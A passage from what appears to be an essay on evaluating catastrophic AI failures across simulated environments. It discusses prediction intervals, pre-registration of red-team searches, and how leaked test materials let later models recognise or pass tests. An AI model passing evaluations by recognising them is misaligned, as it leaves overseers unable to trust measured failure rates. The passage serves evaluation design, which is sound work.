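| 5 | 2.78 | 0.05% to 17% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.09% to 10% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.12% to 8% |

With data from two environments, the interval for the failure rate in a third includes almost any rate. The interval narrows quickly as environments are added, up to about ten, but it never shrinks to a point, because failure rates really do differ between environments.

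Researchers who combine medical studies face the same problem, and many use a slightly more cautious multiplier based on $k-2$, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains. This multiplier widens the interval for five environments to between 0.03% and 25%, and the interval cannot be computed for two. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) found that such intervals can still be too narrow when there are few studies. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, propose a version that typically contains the new result at the intended rate when there are more than three studies.

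A prediction interval also applies only to an environment similar enough to belong in the same group, as *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* emphasises. For example, results from five simulated industrial plants provide little basis for predicting what happens in a wargame.

A large experiment on people suggests that designers' choices can greatly affect a study's results. In *Competition and moral behavior*, 45 independent teams each designed a study of whether competition affects moral behaviour, with 18,123 participants in total. The results varied between designs substantially more than chance would explain. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* found that, in that project and another like it, the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.78, measured in units of the variation between participants. By a common conversion, that is about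 0.25 to 1.4 in log-odds. These figures concern human participants and the size of an effect, so they are only a rough guide to how much the effect of an output target might vary between AI environments.

A claim about which conditions make catastrophe more likely could carry over even if the rate of catastrophe does not. Suppose an output target multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 7.5 on average across five environments. If the standard deviation between environments is 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the target should multiply the odds in a sixth environment by between 1.6 and 34, so we can predict that it will raise the odds, though not by how much. If the standard deviation is 1, the range includes values below one, so the target could make the sixth environment safer.

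If the aim is to learn about environments in general, a fixed number of runs is better spread over more environments. With 10,000 runs, a true average failure rate of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds between environments, the estimated average odds are typically off by a factor of about 2 with two environments and 1.3 with 20. However, building 20 environments costs far more than running two for longer, and 500 runs in each are too few to compare individual models on rare failures.

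### Searching freely and keeping environments secret

Vaccaro argues that low cost makes selective reporting worse, because researchers can try many versions of an experiment and report only one. This is a reply to Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in pre-registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Anyone who doubts a result could cheaply rerun the published version, but that would not reveal the versions tried before it.

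A more serious concern is that a fixed plan could hamper the search for dangerous behaviour. Testers often find a failure by following up something odd, so they need to be free to change the prompts and tools as they go. Vaccaro proposes labelling such work exploratory and then confirming the finding in a separate pre-registered study. This division seems right for rare catastrophes. One team can search freely, freeze the scenario that produced the failure, and rerun it to get an unbiased failure rate. A second team, working from the definition alone, builds another environment only after that rerun.

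Pre-registration can't stop a dishonest team from exploring first and registering afterwards. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template declare how many prompts and models they tried during development, so a team would have to lie in its registration to hide that exploration. A pre-registered test also covers only the versions of an environment named in its plan. Researchers can reduce this problem by registering a set of prompts and settings and reporting the results for all of them.

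Publishing the environments can also compromise later tests. If transcripts, scoring rules or predictions enter a later model's training data, that model may recognise the test or learn how to pass it. A lower failure rate could then mean that the model is safer, or only that its training data described the environment. This is a strong objection to releasing everything at once, and it conflicts with Vaccaro's advice to share full materials.

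Teams can pre-register a test without making their files public straight away. They can publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the files, and release the files after the last run. If anyone altered the files, the code would no longer match. In the meantime, an independent reviewer can hold a copy and check the scoring. The teams can also keep some scenarios private for testing later models. Outsiders can't check those scenarios, so the second team's results depend more on trust, and each private set loses its value once the teams release it.
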